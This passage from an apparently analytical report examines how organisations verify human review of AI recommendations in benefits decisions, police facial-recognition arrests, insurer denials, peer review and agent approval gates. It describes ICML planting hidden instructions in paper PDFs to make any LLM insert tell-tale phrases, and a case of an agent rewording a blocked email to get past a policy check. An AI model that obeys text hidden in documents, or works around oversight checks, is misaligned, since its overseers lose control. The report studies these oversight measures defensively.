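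An office can also test reliance by hiding the AI's recommendation from reviewers on a random selection of claims. Suppose it takes 400 claims on which the AI recommends refusal, shows the recommendation on 200 and hides it on the other 200. Reviewers refuse 190 of the claims where they see it and 160 of those where they don't. The gap is 15 percentage points, give or take about 6, which suggests that around 30 of the 190 refusals happened because reviewers saw the recommendation. This measures reliance directly but doesn't identify which 30 refusals they were. A regulator could act on the result, but a claimant who received one of the 190 refusals would know only that there was about a one in six chance that the AI had changed her outcome. Even a gap of zero would not show that the AI had no influence on any reviewer, because the effects of one who follows it and one who reacts against it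 can cancel out.

Reasons written afterwards are the weakest evidence, since both reviewers in the table would write the same ones. The reasons may not even come from whoever made the decision. Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *The Netherlands* (2026) reports that in early 2025 the District Court of Rotterdam tested an AI tool that drafted the reasons for a sentence after a judge had decided on it. Clerks and judges revised the draft, and the court told the parties about the AI. Because the judge decided first, there is good reason to think that the AI did not choose the sentence. The drafted reasons do not help prove this, since a person could just as easily write convincing reasons for a decision that an AI had made.

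### Arrests on a facial-recognition match

Facial-recognition software compares a photo of an unknown suspect with a database and returns the faces that look most similar. Where police policy treats the result only as a lead, an officer needs other evidence before making an arrest. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* reports on a Washington Post investigation into how well police followed this rule. The Post identified 75 departments that used the software, and 40 of them shared records of cases that had led to arrests. The records of 17 departments were not detailed enough to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the matches. Of the other 23 departments, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of these cases contradicted the departments' internal policies, according to the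 reporters' summary in Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*.

The 17 departments may have done better or worse than the rest, but their records were too poor to show which. This let them avoid scrutiny, which is a good reason for the rule itself to require record-keeping.

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky treated a similar rule as a constitutional requirement. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge's view that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Osorio alleges in his complaint that the department's policy already treated face recognition matches only as leads. The detective denies wrongdoing,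 and the judge has decided only that the lawsuit may continue.

Police can try to satisfy a sole-basis rule by showing the matched person's photo to a witness in a line-up. But the software picked that person because he looks like the culprit, and a witness may pick him for the same reason. Suppose half of all matches are right, and a witness picks the matched person 90% of the time if he is guilty. If an innocent matched person looked no more like the culprit than the others in the line-up, the witness might pick him 10% of the time. A pick would then raise the probability that the matched person is guilty from 50% to 90%. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 60% of the time, a pick raises that probability only to 60%. Of 14 publicly known arrests based on false matches, Yu and Wessler count at least seven that followed tainted line-ups. Both work for the American Civil Liberties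 Union (ACLU), which represents some of the people arrested.

In one of the 14 cases, police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, had a match and a restaurant employee who picked Robert Dillon from a line-up. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), they did not tell the court that an employee had described the suspect as a regular customer, that Dillon lived five hours away, or that a licence-plate reader search had found no trace of his car nearby. These are the plaintiff's allegations. If they are true, the police had evidence independent of the match that pointed away from Dillon.

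In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition software wrongly flagged his driver's licence photo as a likely match for a thief in a watch shop. In 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its procedures (White, Associated Press, 2024). Under the settlement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), police cannot arrest someone based only on a match and a line-up. They must establish probable cause by other methods and have "additional independent reliable evidence". They also need an independent basis before holding a line-up.

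This goes further than a sole-basis rule, because the case against the suspect has to be strong enough without the match. It is still a test of what the file contains, so an officer could meet it and yet have arrested the suspect mainly because of the match. But an innocent person would be much better protected than before. The settlement also required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed a match between February 2017 and August 2023. Auditors had to record the independent evidence in each case and notify the prosecutor if there was none.

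In Detroit, two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on every match. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) quotes the police department as saying that it had introduced three independent sign-offs after Williams's arrest. If they were in force by February 2023, they did not stop Detroit police from arresting Porcha Woodruff on another false match. Three reviewers can all make the same mistake because they are looking at the same pair of similar faces.

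A court can't apply any of these rules if it doesn't know that police used the software. In Louisiana, sheriff's deputies obtained warrants for Randal Quran Reid and others on the word of "a credible source", and none of the affidavits mentioned facial recognition. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that Reid's lawsuit ended in a $200,000 settlement. In the Tolbert case, a Cleveland detective wrote that police had "received an identification" from an intelligence centre. The centre had used Clearview AI's facial-recognition software, and its report warned officers to verify the result independently. The trial judge threw out the evidence from the search, but the appeal court sent the case back because the judge had not ruled on whether the affidavit was false or misleading. The case was on appeal again by April 2026, and the *Amicus Curiae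 Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) argued that the rest of the affidavit could not justify the search. Detroit's settlement addresses this problem by requiring officers to attach the facial-recognition report to any warrant request.

### Denials of care under SB 1120

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI and other software to assess whether treatment is medically necessary, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on the basis of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. That reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's individual circumstances and, where applicable, clinical history.

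SB 1120 allows a doctor to consider the software's assessment. If she reads the patient's records, finds the case finely balanced and uses that assessment to decide it, she appears to comply, unless a court decides that the software has supplanted her judgement, which the law also forbids. SB 1120 is therefore closest to a sole-basis rule, with a list of the other things she has to consider. In the dispute over the 1.2-second reviews by Cigna's doctors, the parties disagree about what work the law required. Under SB 1120, an inspector can use the list to ask whether the doctor opened the patient's records and what she found there, although an insurer could argue from the words "where applicable" that some denials don't require the records.

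Hiding the software's assessment from the doctor helps show that she decided for herself only if she cannot infer it from which requests reach her. If the software approves some requests and sends her the rest, she knows that it did not approve any of the requests she sees. An insurer has good reason to work this way because SB 1120's ban does not cover approvals. The insurer could hide the assessment again by mixing in requests that the software would have approved. Suppose she denies 75 of 100 requests the software did not approve and 14 of the 20 added ones. Either the software approves too much or she treats a request's arrival on her desk as a reason to deny it. A blind second review of the 14 denials would show which explanation is right.

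### Peer reviewers and hidden text

In 2026, ICML, a large machine-learning conference, applied two policies on large language models (LLMs) to its paper reviewers at the same time. Policy A banned LLM use, while Policy B let reviewers use LLMs to understand a paper and polish a review. The organisers' statement, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), says they put nobody who had strongly preferred Policy B under Policy A.

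To detect breaches, the organisers hid an instruction in every paper's PDF that told any LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew each paper's two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000, which allows about 14 billion pairs. An honest review that happened to contain 10 phrases from the dictionary would contain 45 pairs, so the chance that one of them was the paper's own pair would be about 1 in 320 million. The organisers calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged even one review under Policy A. A person also checked each flagged review, in case the reviewer had only been commenting on the hidden text.

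The method varies the AI's output at random, as the benefits office did when it hid recommendations, but it can identify individual cases. The office compared only two versions, so it needed hundreds of claims, whereas ICML had billions of possible versions, so finding the right pair in a single review was enough to show that the review included an LLM's output.

Agarwal and colleagues found 795 such reviews by 506 reviewers. They deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers, who were reviewing in return for the chance to submit. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows this penalty regardless of a paper's merit. The 795 were about 1% of all reviews, including those under Policy B, so the share under Policy A must have been higher.

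A review without the phrases is very weak evidence that the reviewer did not rely on an LLM. Most of the models the organisers tested followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. The method was public for almost the whole review period, and anyone who knew about it could evade it. It also detects only copied text, so it would miss a reviewer who asked an LLM whether to accept the paper and then wrote up its opinion in her own words. It could catch a colleague who had formed her own view and had the LLM write it up, although she relied on the LLM less.

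That mismatch matters a great deal under a rule like Policy B, but not under a no-use rule, which both of them broke. *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026) argues that even a perfectly accurate detector would not be enough to hold reviewers accountable, because anyone it caught could claim to have used AI only to polish a draft. That claim would admit a violation of Policy A, but it could be a complete defence under Policy B. Detection through hidden text in the paper would make the claim less believable, because polishing a draft doesn't require giving the LLM the paper.

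Another machine-learning conference, ICLR, let reviewers use LLMs in 2026 if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) cites an estimate that 21% of the conference's reviews were entirely AI-generated. Naito objects to relying on disclosure because, if nobody can verify disclosures at scale, readers must still treat every text as possibly AI-generated.

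### Reviewers who ask an AI to do the checking

A reviewer's own use of AI can undermine almost all of this evidence. Suppose the benefits office hides its AI's recommendation until the reviewer has entered a decision, but she photographs the payslips and asks a chatbot on her phone what to do. If she follows its answer, the log will still show that she opened the right document, recorded a decision before seeing the official output and gave a specific written reason. Unless the office can rule out her use of other AI systems, it can claim only that she did not rely on the official one.

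Naito argues that when one AI checks another, somebody must verify the second system too, and that an accountable person who approves an output on the word of an unverified checker "certifies what has not been reviewed". This is convincing when a reviewer signs only because a chatbot told her that the recommendation looks right, since nobody has validated anything. The chatbot's agreement also doesn't satisfy a sole-basis rule, because the decision then rests on two AI outputs and no human judgement. But if the chatbot tells her that the AI counted the May payslip twice, and she checks and finds that it did, she has validated the point herself and the chatbot has saved her time.

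The office could borrow ICML's method and hide an instruction in the documents of invented claims that tells a chatbot to include a set phrase, which would then appear in findings copied from it. The office should not do this in real claims, where the hidden text might mislead its own AI. The method would catch only careless copying, as at ICML. A more practical step is to give reviewers an approved tool for checking documents and log their questions and its answers. An inspector could then see whether a reviewer asked where the May income came from or only whether she should refuse the claim.

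## Runtime controls: approval gates, forced steps and blocked actions

Runtime controls can force a reviewer to take certain steps. Software can hide the AI's recommendation until she has entered her own decision, or hold a letter, a payment or the next screen until she has done what the office requires. She may still complete these steps without thinking.

### How an approval gate works

Suppose the AI in the benefits office recommends refusing a claim. This triggers the gate, and the software holds the refusal letter until a reviewer makes a choice. She sees the recommendation, the AI's reasons and the claimant's documents, and can approve the refusal, overturn it or pass the claim to a senior colleague. The software then checks that she has authority over this kind of claim, records her choice and the time, and sends or cancels the letter.

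The gate fails if the AI can send letters some other way. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) propose a design in which the AI never holds the passwords for the systems it acts on. A separate program holds them and needs a controller's permission before every consequential action. An employee could still get around the gate by editing the claims database directly, and Bhadane and colleagues accept that their design can't prevent this.

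An approval gate has to check that the person approving a case has the authority to do so, as well as access to the software. In one example, the rules require a senior underwriter to approve insurance for a property worth $8.2 million, but a junior underwriter approves it. An access check would let this through because the junior is allowed to use the software. The gate has to compare the property's value with the junior's approval limit and send the case to a senior underwriter.

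Offices also need a way to make exceptions. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) describes a machine-readable format in which each rule allows an action, denies it or sends it to a person. Any exception must have a named approver, a justification and an expiry date. If a manager lifts an approval gate for a busy week, the gate returns when the exception expires.

The gate's log should include blocked actions. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a policy check blocks an AI agent's email, and the agent changes the text, tries again and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or worked around the rule. In the paper's tests, checking each action in advance and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds, so the main burden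 of a gate is the reviewer's time.

### Other steps that software can force

Two-person approval holds the letter until two different accounts have approved it. The software should hide the first reviewer's answer from the second, as in a blind second review. Two-person approval also needs more staff. If the five reviewers had to approve every claim twice in the same 150 hours, each would have 4.5 minutes per claim instead of 9. Lijo's formula gives one reviewer an 83% chance of finding an error in 9 minutes, if the average search time is 5 minutes. Two reviewers with 4.5 minutes each would have a 59% chance separately and an 83% chance between them, provided their misses are unrelated. The office would gain nothing, and would catch fewer errors if both reviewers tended to miss the same ones.

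A minimum viewing time keeps the "approve" button disabled for a set period, such as two minutes, after the reviewer opens a claim. The log records when the button became active and when she pressed it. She could spend the wait doing something else. She could also open ten claims at once so that their timers run simultaneously, so the software should count time on only one claim at a time.

When reasons are compulsory, the software rejects a decision until the reviewer has entered one, and it stores what she wrote. The office should require a reason whether she accepts or overturns a recommendation, because requiring one only when she overturns it makes agreeing easier. Separate fields for the figure and its source document are better than an empty box, which she could fill with "see file".

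With compulsory opening of sources, the "approve" button stays grey until the reviewer has opened the payslips, but she may not read them. The office could instead ask her to type the total from the payslips before the software shows the AI's figure. She can't copy a number she hasn't seen, so her entry is much better evidence that she checked. If she enters £1,910 and the AI used £2,100, the software can show the difference.

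Software can check some facts so that the reviewer doesn't have to. Before a claim reaches her, it can confirm that every required document is there, add up the payslips and compare the total with the limit. If something doesn't match, it holds the claim, shows her the mismatch and records it. Bhadane and colleagues give the example of an AI that summarises three recorded problems with a property as "one material issue", a contradiction that software can detect if the original three are still on file. But software can't determine whether a professional judgement is right, and if it misreads a payslip, it will get the same wrong answer every time.

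| Control | What it guarantees, if nobody can bypass the software | What it only encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | No refusal goes out without approval from an authorised account | Weighing the recommendation |
| Two-person approval | Two accounts approved | Two independent checks |
| Minimum viewing time | The claim was open for that long | Using the time to check |
| Compulsory reason | There is text in the box | Having a reason before deciding |
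| Own answer first | The reviewer entered an answer before the software showed the AI's | Forming a real view, and keeping it when it is right |
| Compulsory opening of sources | The documents were on screen | Comparing them with the recommendation |
| Automatic check | The claim waits if the listed facts don't match | Attention to what software can't check |

### When an approval goes stale

If a claim changes after a reviewer properly approves it, software that acts on the approval can do the wrong thing. In Bhadane and colleagues' main example, an insurer's AI agent is allowed to approve claims below $5,000 without a senior colleague. It approves one for $4,800, and then a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. If the insurer pays based on the earlier approval, nobody with the necessary authority has agreed to the payment.

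The same could happen in the benefits office. On Monday a reviewer approves a refusal because the claimant's average income of £1,910 a month is over the £1,700 limit. On Tuesday the claimant sends a letter from her employer correcting the May payslip. On Wednesday the software posts the refusal. The log correctly shows that an authorised reviewer approved it two days before it took effect, but nobody has reviewed the claim in light of the employer's letter.

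The remedy is to tie the approval to a particular version of the claim. When the reviewer approves, the software stores the facts, documents, rules and authority her decision depended on. If any of these changes, the approval lapses and the claim goes back to her. A change to something her decision didn't depend on, such as a phone number, has no effect on the approval. A lapsed approval stays lapsed even if the original information is restored. Just before sending the letter, the software checks that the approval is still valid, then accepts no new information until the letter is sent.

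Someone has to decide which changes matter to an approval. Bhadane and colleagues treated every change as relevant in five invented cases, each with 10 to 20 irrelevant events. The software re-evaluated approvals 74 times and cancelled five unnecessarily. With a list of relevant facts it did neither, but an incomplete list will let stale approvals through.

They also ran the design on 42 scripted cases, in which later events undermined 15 approvals. It identified all 15, stopping 14 actions in advance and compensating for one that had already gone ahead. It sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with 5 under a system that never rechecked. The four researchers wrote the cases themselves, and two of them have email addresses at RunCtrl, apparently a vendor of such software. They acknowledge that simply rechecking the amount before payment would also have caught some of the stale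 approvals. The test shows that the design does what they specified, but it can't measure how often approvals go stale in a real office.

### Does answering first help?

Runtime controls can make an approval expire more easily than they can make a reviewer think. Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for steps that interrupt a quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision and push the person to analyse the case. One example is requiring the reviewer to give her own answer before she sees the AI's.

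In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps on 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or press a button to ask for it.

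| Picking the ingredient | Suggestion shown at once | With a forced step | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right on all pictures | 56% | 57% | 42% |

On this measure, the forced steps clearly reduced over-reliance, although participants still did much worse on those pictures than people without AI. The three steps did not differ reliably from each other. When Buçinca and colleagues also counted the substitute, the fall in following wrong advice could have been due to chance.

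In the last row, accuracy rose by 19 points on a quarter of the pictures but barely changed overall, so it must have fallen by about 5 points on the others, where the AI was right. In the benefits office, where only 5% of recommendations are wrong, the same changes would add about 10 correct decisions per 1,000 claims and lose about 48. This is a rough calculation from rounded averages on a very different task, but it is a good reason to measure mistaken overrides, as well as missed errors, before and after introducing a forced step.

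A trial with physicians, published in November 2026, was less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 participants to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change theirs.

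Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first round to 58% in the last, and answering before seeing the AI's output made no difference overall. Among participants who did answer first, those initial answers did not get significantly worse over the four rounds. From the second round on, participants' final answers were less accurate than these unaided ones, so the AI was making them worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, because their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the system. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's decline unprompted, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes.

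In the last round, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The pattern over the four rounds differed between the groups by more than chance would easily explain. The last-round gap is much less certain, because the variation within each group is compatible with anything from a 27-point disadvantage to a 2-point advantage for answering first. In that round, the researchers also deliberately paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that the system was failing, so they can't separate the effect of the mismatch from the effect of the wrong advice.

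The trial has other limits. Eighteen of the 48 participants counted as physicians were final-year medical students. Everyone went through the rounds in the same order, and nobody could examine a patient or look at other test results. It is also unusual for an AI to go from 90% right to always wrong within 40 cases. The first round is closer to ordinary use, and in that round the participants were 81% accurate, which was lower than the AI they were overseeing.

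The results of the two experiments may differ because the forced step made people do work they might otherwise have skipped in only one of them. Without it, a participant who saw a suggested ingredient could accept it without studying the picture. The physicians had to classify each recording either way. Answering first gave them an opinion of their own, but no new evidence to defend it with when the AI disagreed. If this explanation is right, answering first should help the benefits office most with reviewers who would otherwise not open the payslips.

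Other findings are also mixed. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants with support from a supposed AI, which they received either before or after giving their own judgement. Incorrect support affected their judgements. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forced steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The steps failed particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, and Buçinca and colleagues also found larger benefits, on average, for people who do. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give to language models, cites work in which forced steps may have made automation bias worse.

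Making reviewers answer first can still be worthwhile because it produces evidence of reliance, and Schlicker and colleagues think it may help preserve skills. But an office shouldn't assume that it raises the catch rate, which the office can measure directly by planting errors.

### Showing reviewers where to look

Checking is harder when an AI agent has carried out a long task and the reviewer has to find one bad step among dozens. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies run at Microsoft with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Magentic-UI already had an approval gate that made it ask the user before an irreversible action, such as paying. The studies, with 12 people in each, examined whether users could tell that something had gone wrong.

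In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In another task, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping cart that contained two, and the participant believed the log.

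The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Participants used each summary on different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

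For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked the checklist to the evidence and compared it with the ordinary log. Participants who correctly spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the log. Overall accuracy was 77% with the interface and 73% with the log, which the researchers did not consider a meaningful difference. But when participants wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the interface and 3.6 with the log. The interface may have contributed to this by showing a green tick beside any requirement that the agent's log recorded as met, even if the log was wrong.

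With 12 people, even the time saving could be due to chance. Participants could also do the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Although the evidence was one click away, they often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. A benefits office that forces reviewers to open documents should leave the arithmetic to software and direct reviewers to questions like whether a £400 deposit was wages or a loan.

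### Approval fatigue

Coding agents provide the best figures on how people respond to repeated approval gates. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, puts the figure at 97%. The company uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

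These rates prove little on their own, because most commands are safe. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were working in a test environment and had no project of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Users do seem to pay attention to some gates. Anthropic also reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections surely reflect the user's taste rather than an error in the plan, but a user who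 rejects a plan has probably looked at it.

Experienced users approve less by hand. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let the tool approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9%. Experienced users seem to be moving from what Baum and Laux call a gate to a switch, letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong. These figures can't show whether the change reflects good judgement or fatigue.

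Users can also turn the gate off. By August, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed the permission prompts or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands. A benefits office should not give its reviewers that option, because a gate they can switch off does not guarantee review.

Toolmakers have responded by asking users for approval less often. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe how the coding tool Cursor uses a second AI model to judge actions that its standing rules don't cover. That model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and explains why, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue. Only about 7% of chats interrupt the user. But such checks make mistakes. In earlier tests, Anthropic's version let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and the company advised against using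 it to replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

The benefits office can't hand its refusals to a second AI if the law requires a person to be involved, but it can avoid unnecessary prompts. If the software required separate approval of the income figure, the household, the savings, the decision and the letter, each reviewer would click "approve" 1,000 times a week, compared with 200 times if it required one approval per claim.

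### What a gate achieves when people just click

A sceptic could conclude from these figures that approval gates make people click but do little else. Adding the testers' decisions to Anthropic's automatic check would hardly have helped. The testers refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands instead of 89.0%.

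But a gate limits the damage even when reviewers approve everything unread. Suppose a faulty update makes the benefits AI recommend refusing every claim. Without a gate, the software could send 1,000 refusals within minutes. With a gate and a two-minute minimum viewing time, five reviewers could approve at most 150 in an hour, which gives the manager time to notice that nobody is getting a grant and stop the rest.

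A gate also records who approved each refusal, so a claimant or an inspector can ask that person what she checked. This benefit is limited, because she may have lacked the time or authority to do anything but approve. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that the usual logs of agents' steps create "an illusion of accountability", and a list of approvals can do the same. If the office treats the name as proof of review, it may stop looking for the errors that get through.

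The best argument for a gate is that it stops a claim while the reviewer can still change the outcome. Without one, even a careful reviewer may not see the claim until the refusal has reached the claimant. The gate also gives the office a chance to show the reviewer the payslips. Whether she uses the pause depends largely on how many other claims are waiting and on what happens to her if she withholds approval.

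## Process controls: authority, training, workload, sanctions and audit

Software can hold a refusal letter until the reviewer has opened the payslips, but her employer decides how many claims she gets and what happens to her when she disagrees with the AI. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) covers these choices in its guide, which also suggests planting errors. It announced the final version in a press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

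The guide has four parts. In the benefits office, they would work roughly as follows.

| Part | What the office would do | How it should change the reviewer's work |
|---|---|---|
| People | Let her use facts the AI doesn't have, and teach her how it reaches a recommendation | She looks for what the AI could not know |
| Technology and design | Explain scores, avoid alarming colours, let her correct wrong data | She judges the claim before a red label does it for her |
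| Process | Give her enough time, the power to overrule the AI, and colleagues to ask | She can afford to check and isn't afraid to disagree |
| Governance | Write the policy down, train her, test and monitor the review | Her manager notices if she stops checking, and looks for the cause |

The authority stresses that this is not a checklist, because the right measures depend on the decision. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* notes that the final version asks organisations to monitor override rates, among other things. The draft uses those rates only as a starting point for further investigation, and they can support little more than that.

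Some of the design advice needs no new software. The authority warns that if an office sorts people alphabetically by town, someone from Amsterdam may be more likely to face an investigation than someone from Zoetermeer. The benefits office could have the same problem with surnames. If reviewers started at A every Monday and were rushing by Friday, claimants called Young would always get a hurried check. A manager can fix that by shuffling the queue.

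### Authority on paper and in practice

In one of the Dutch authority's examples, a monitoring system emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager has formal authority over the result and sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to change it.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. The designers meant the algorithm only to advise, and clerks could change the profile. But Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that many clerks treated the computer's decision as final. Staff corrected fewer than 4% of profiles.

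A rate that low is unlikely to mean that the algorithm was very good, because the ministry had tuned the scoring to put about 60% of people in the middle profile and 20% in each of the others, without a statistical analysis of what help they needed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that the clerks were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to overrule it.

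Part of the reason was how the job centres introduced the tool. Staff already knew from the handbook that the system recorded every change. In an interview that the Dutch authority quotes, one adviser recalled that the trainer, who had helped to design the tool, warned them not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it" and they would have to explain themselves. Clerks also had to justify a profile only if it differed from the algorithm's, so agreeing was less work.

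A simple calculation suggests how much such a cost can matter. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability $q$ that the AI's recommendation is wrong. Let $M$ be the harm of leaving a wrong recommendation in place, $F$ the harm of overturning a correct one, and $x$ the trouble she brings on herself by overruling the AI at all. If she weighs her own trouble like any other harm, she overrules it when $qM > (1-q)F + x$, or

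$$q > \frac{F + x}{M + F}$$

If both mistakes are equally bad ($M = F = 1$) and overruling the AI puts no extra burden on her ($x = 0$), she overrules it whenever its recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If $x$ is 0.5, she has to be 75% sure the recommendation is wrong. If $x$ is 1, she never overrules the AI, however obvious the mistake. An office can remove much of this burden by asking for the same written finding whether she agrees or disagrees.

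Polish clerks also found ways around the algorithm. Some changed the answers they entered until it produced the profile they wanted, and Niklas describes clerks who adjusted profiles to suit the unemployed person. An override log would count all of these cases as agreement. So staff who are afraid to overrule the AI can end up entering false data instead, which also hides from their manager how often they think the AI is wrong.

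*How context matters* (2025), an article on welfare administration, points out that earlier research on oversight concentrated on people's cognitive limitations. A course on automation bias would have done little for the Polish clerks who disliked a profile but left it alone, because the computer's output had not misled them. They needed to know that nobody would hold a correction against them, and they needed somewhere to raise doubts. Organisations that answered the Dutch consultation asked for such a place, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*.

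### What training can change

Austria's employment service developed a similar system, AMAS, and trained its staff to disagree with it. AMAS used data such as age, gender, education and health to estimate a jobseeker's chances of finding work, and assigned the person to one of three groups. The Austrian data protection authority banned it in August 2020, and the case went through the courts for five years. In December 2023 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, allowed the authority's appeal against a first ruling in the service's favour. The Dutch authority cites that judgment for the principle that an organisation must train and instruct reviewers not to accept an algorithm's results uncritically.

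The lower court then reconsidered the case and ruled in September 2025 that AMAS did not make automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. Advisers always interviewed the jobseeker before they assessed her chances. Their training told them to consider factors AMAS had no data on, such as debts, housing and motivation, and they were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from its result. The software could not overwrite their corrections. Each regional office had someone who could check a doubtful result, and the service monitored changes so it could intervene if advisers accepted results routinely.

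The ruling helps an office that can document its training, but it is weak evidence that the training worked. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. The court replied that there were "no indications" that these advisers would do so, given their instructions and the monitoring. AMAS had only run as a pilot. By the time of the ruling, the service had deleted all the data and the project had ended, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) adds that the authority could still try an extraordinary appeal.

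The Dutch authority's list of training topics is practical. Reviewers should learn which inputs matter most to the algorithm, how often it is wrong and how to reject its output. They should be able to justify accepting a result as well as rejecting one. Trainers should not present the algorithm as infallible or encourage reviewers to favour the organisation's interests. The list also includes automation bias, but training on this topic is the most likely to fall short because people can know about a bias and still have it.

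Feedback may work better than a warning. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants knew from the start that code could pass the automatic check and still be wrong, but they fixed a much larger share of these silent defects after seeing their first results. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. Still, a reviewer who sees a mistake she missed learns something more specific than a general warning that people trust machines too much.

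Professional training doesn't solve the problem either. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a trial in which 40 clinicians used AI to diagnose torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with the AI's help. Facts taught in a course can also go out of date. The physicians in the heart-sound trial had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, and few noticed when that stopped being true.

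The benefits office would probably do better with a three-hour session on 20 of the AI's real mistakes, in which reviewers try to find each one in the file before they see the answer. Training five reviewers this way takes 15 hours of staff time, enough to review 100 claims. The manager can train two of them first and compare everyone's results on planted errors a month later. The comparison will be rough with so few people, but it is better evidence of whether the training works than an attendance list.

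### Nine minutes for everyone or thirty for a few

Training does not help a reviewer who has no time to use it. The Dutch authority cites research on content moderators at a large social network, who typically had a few seconds to decide on each post. It sets no minimum time, because the time needed depends on the decision, but suggests going through real or invented cases with reviewers to find out how long a check takes.

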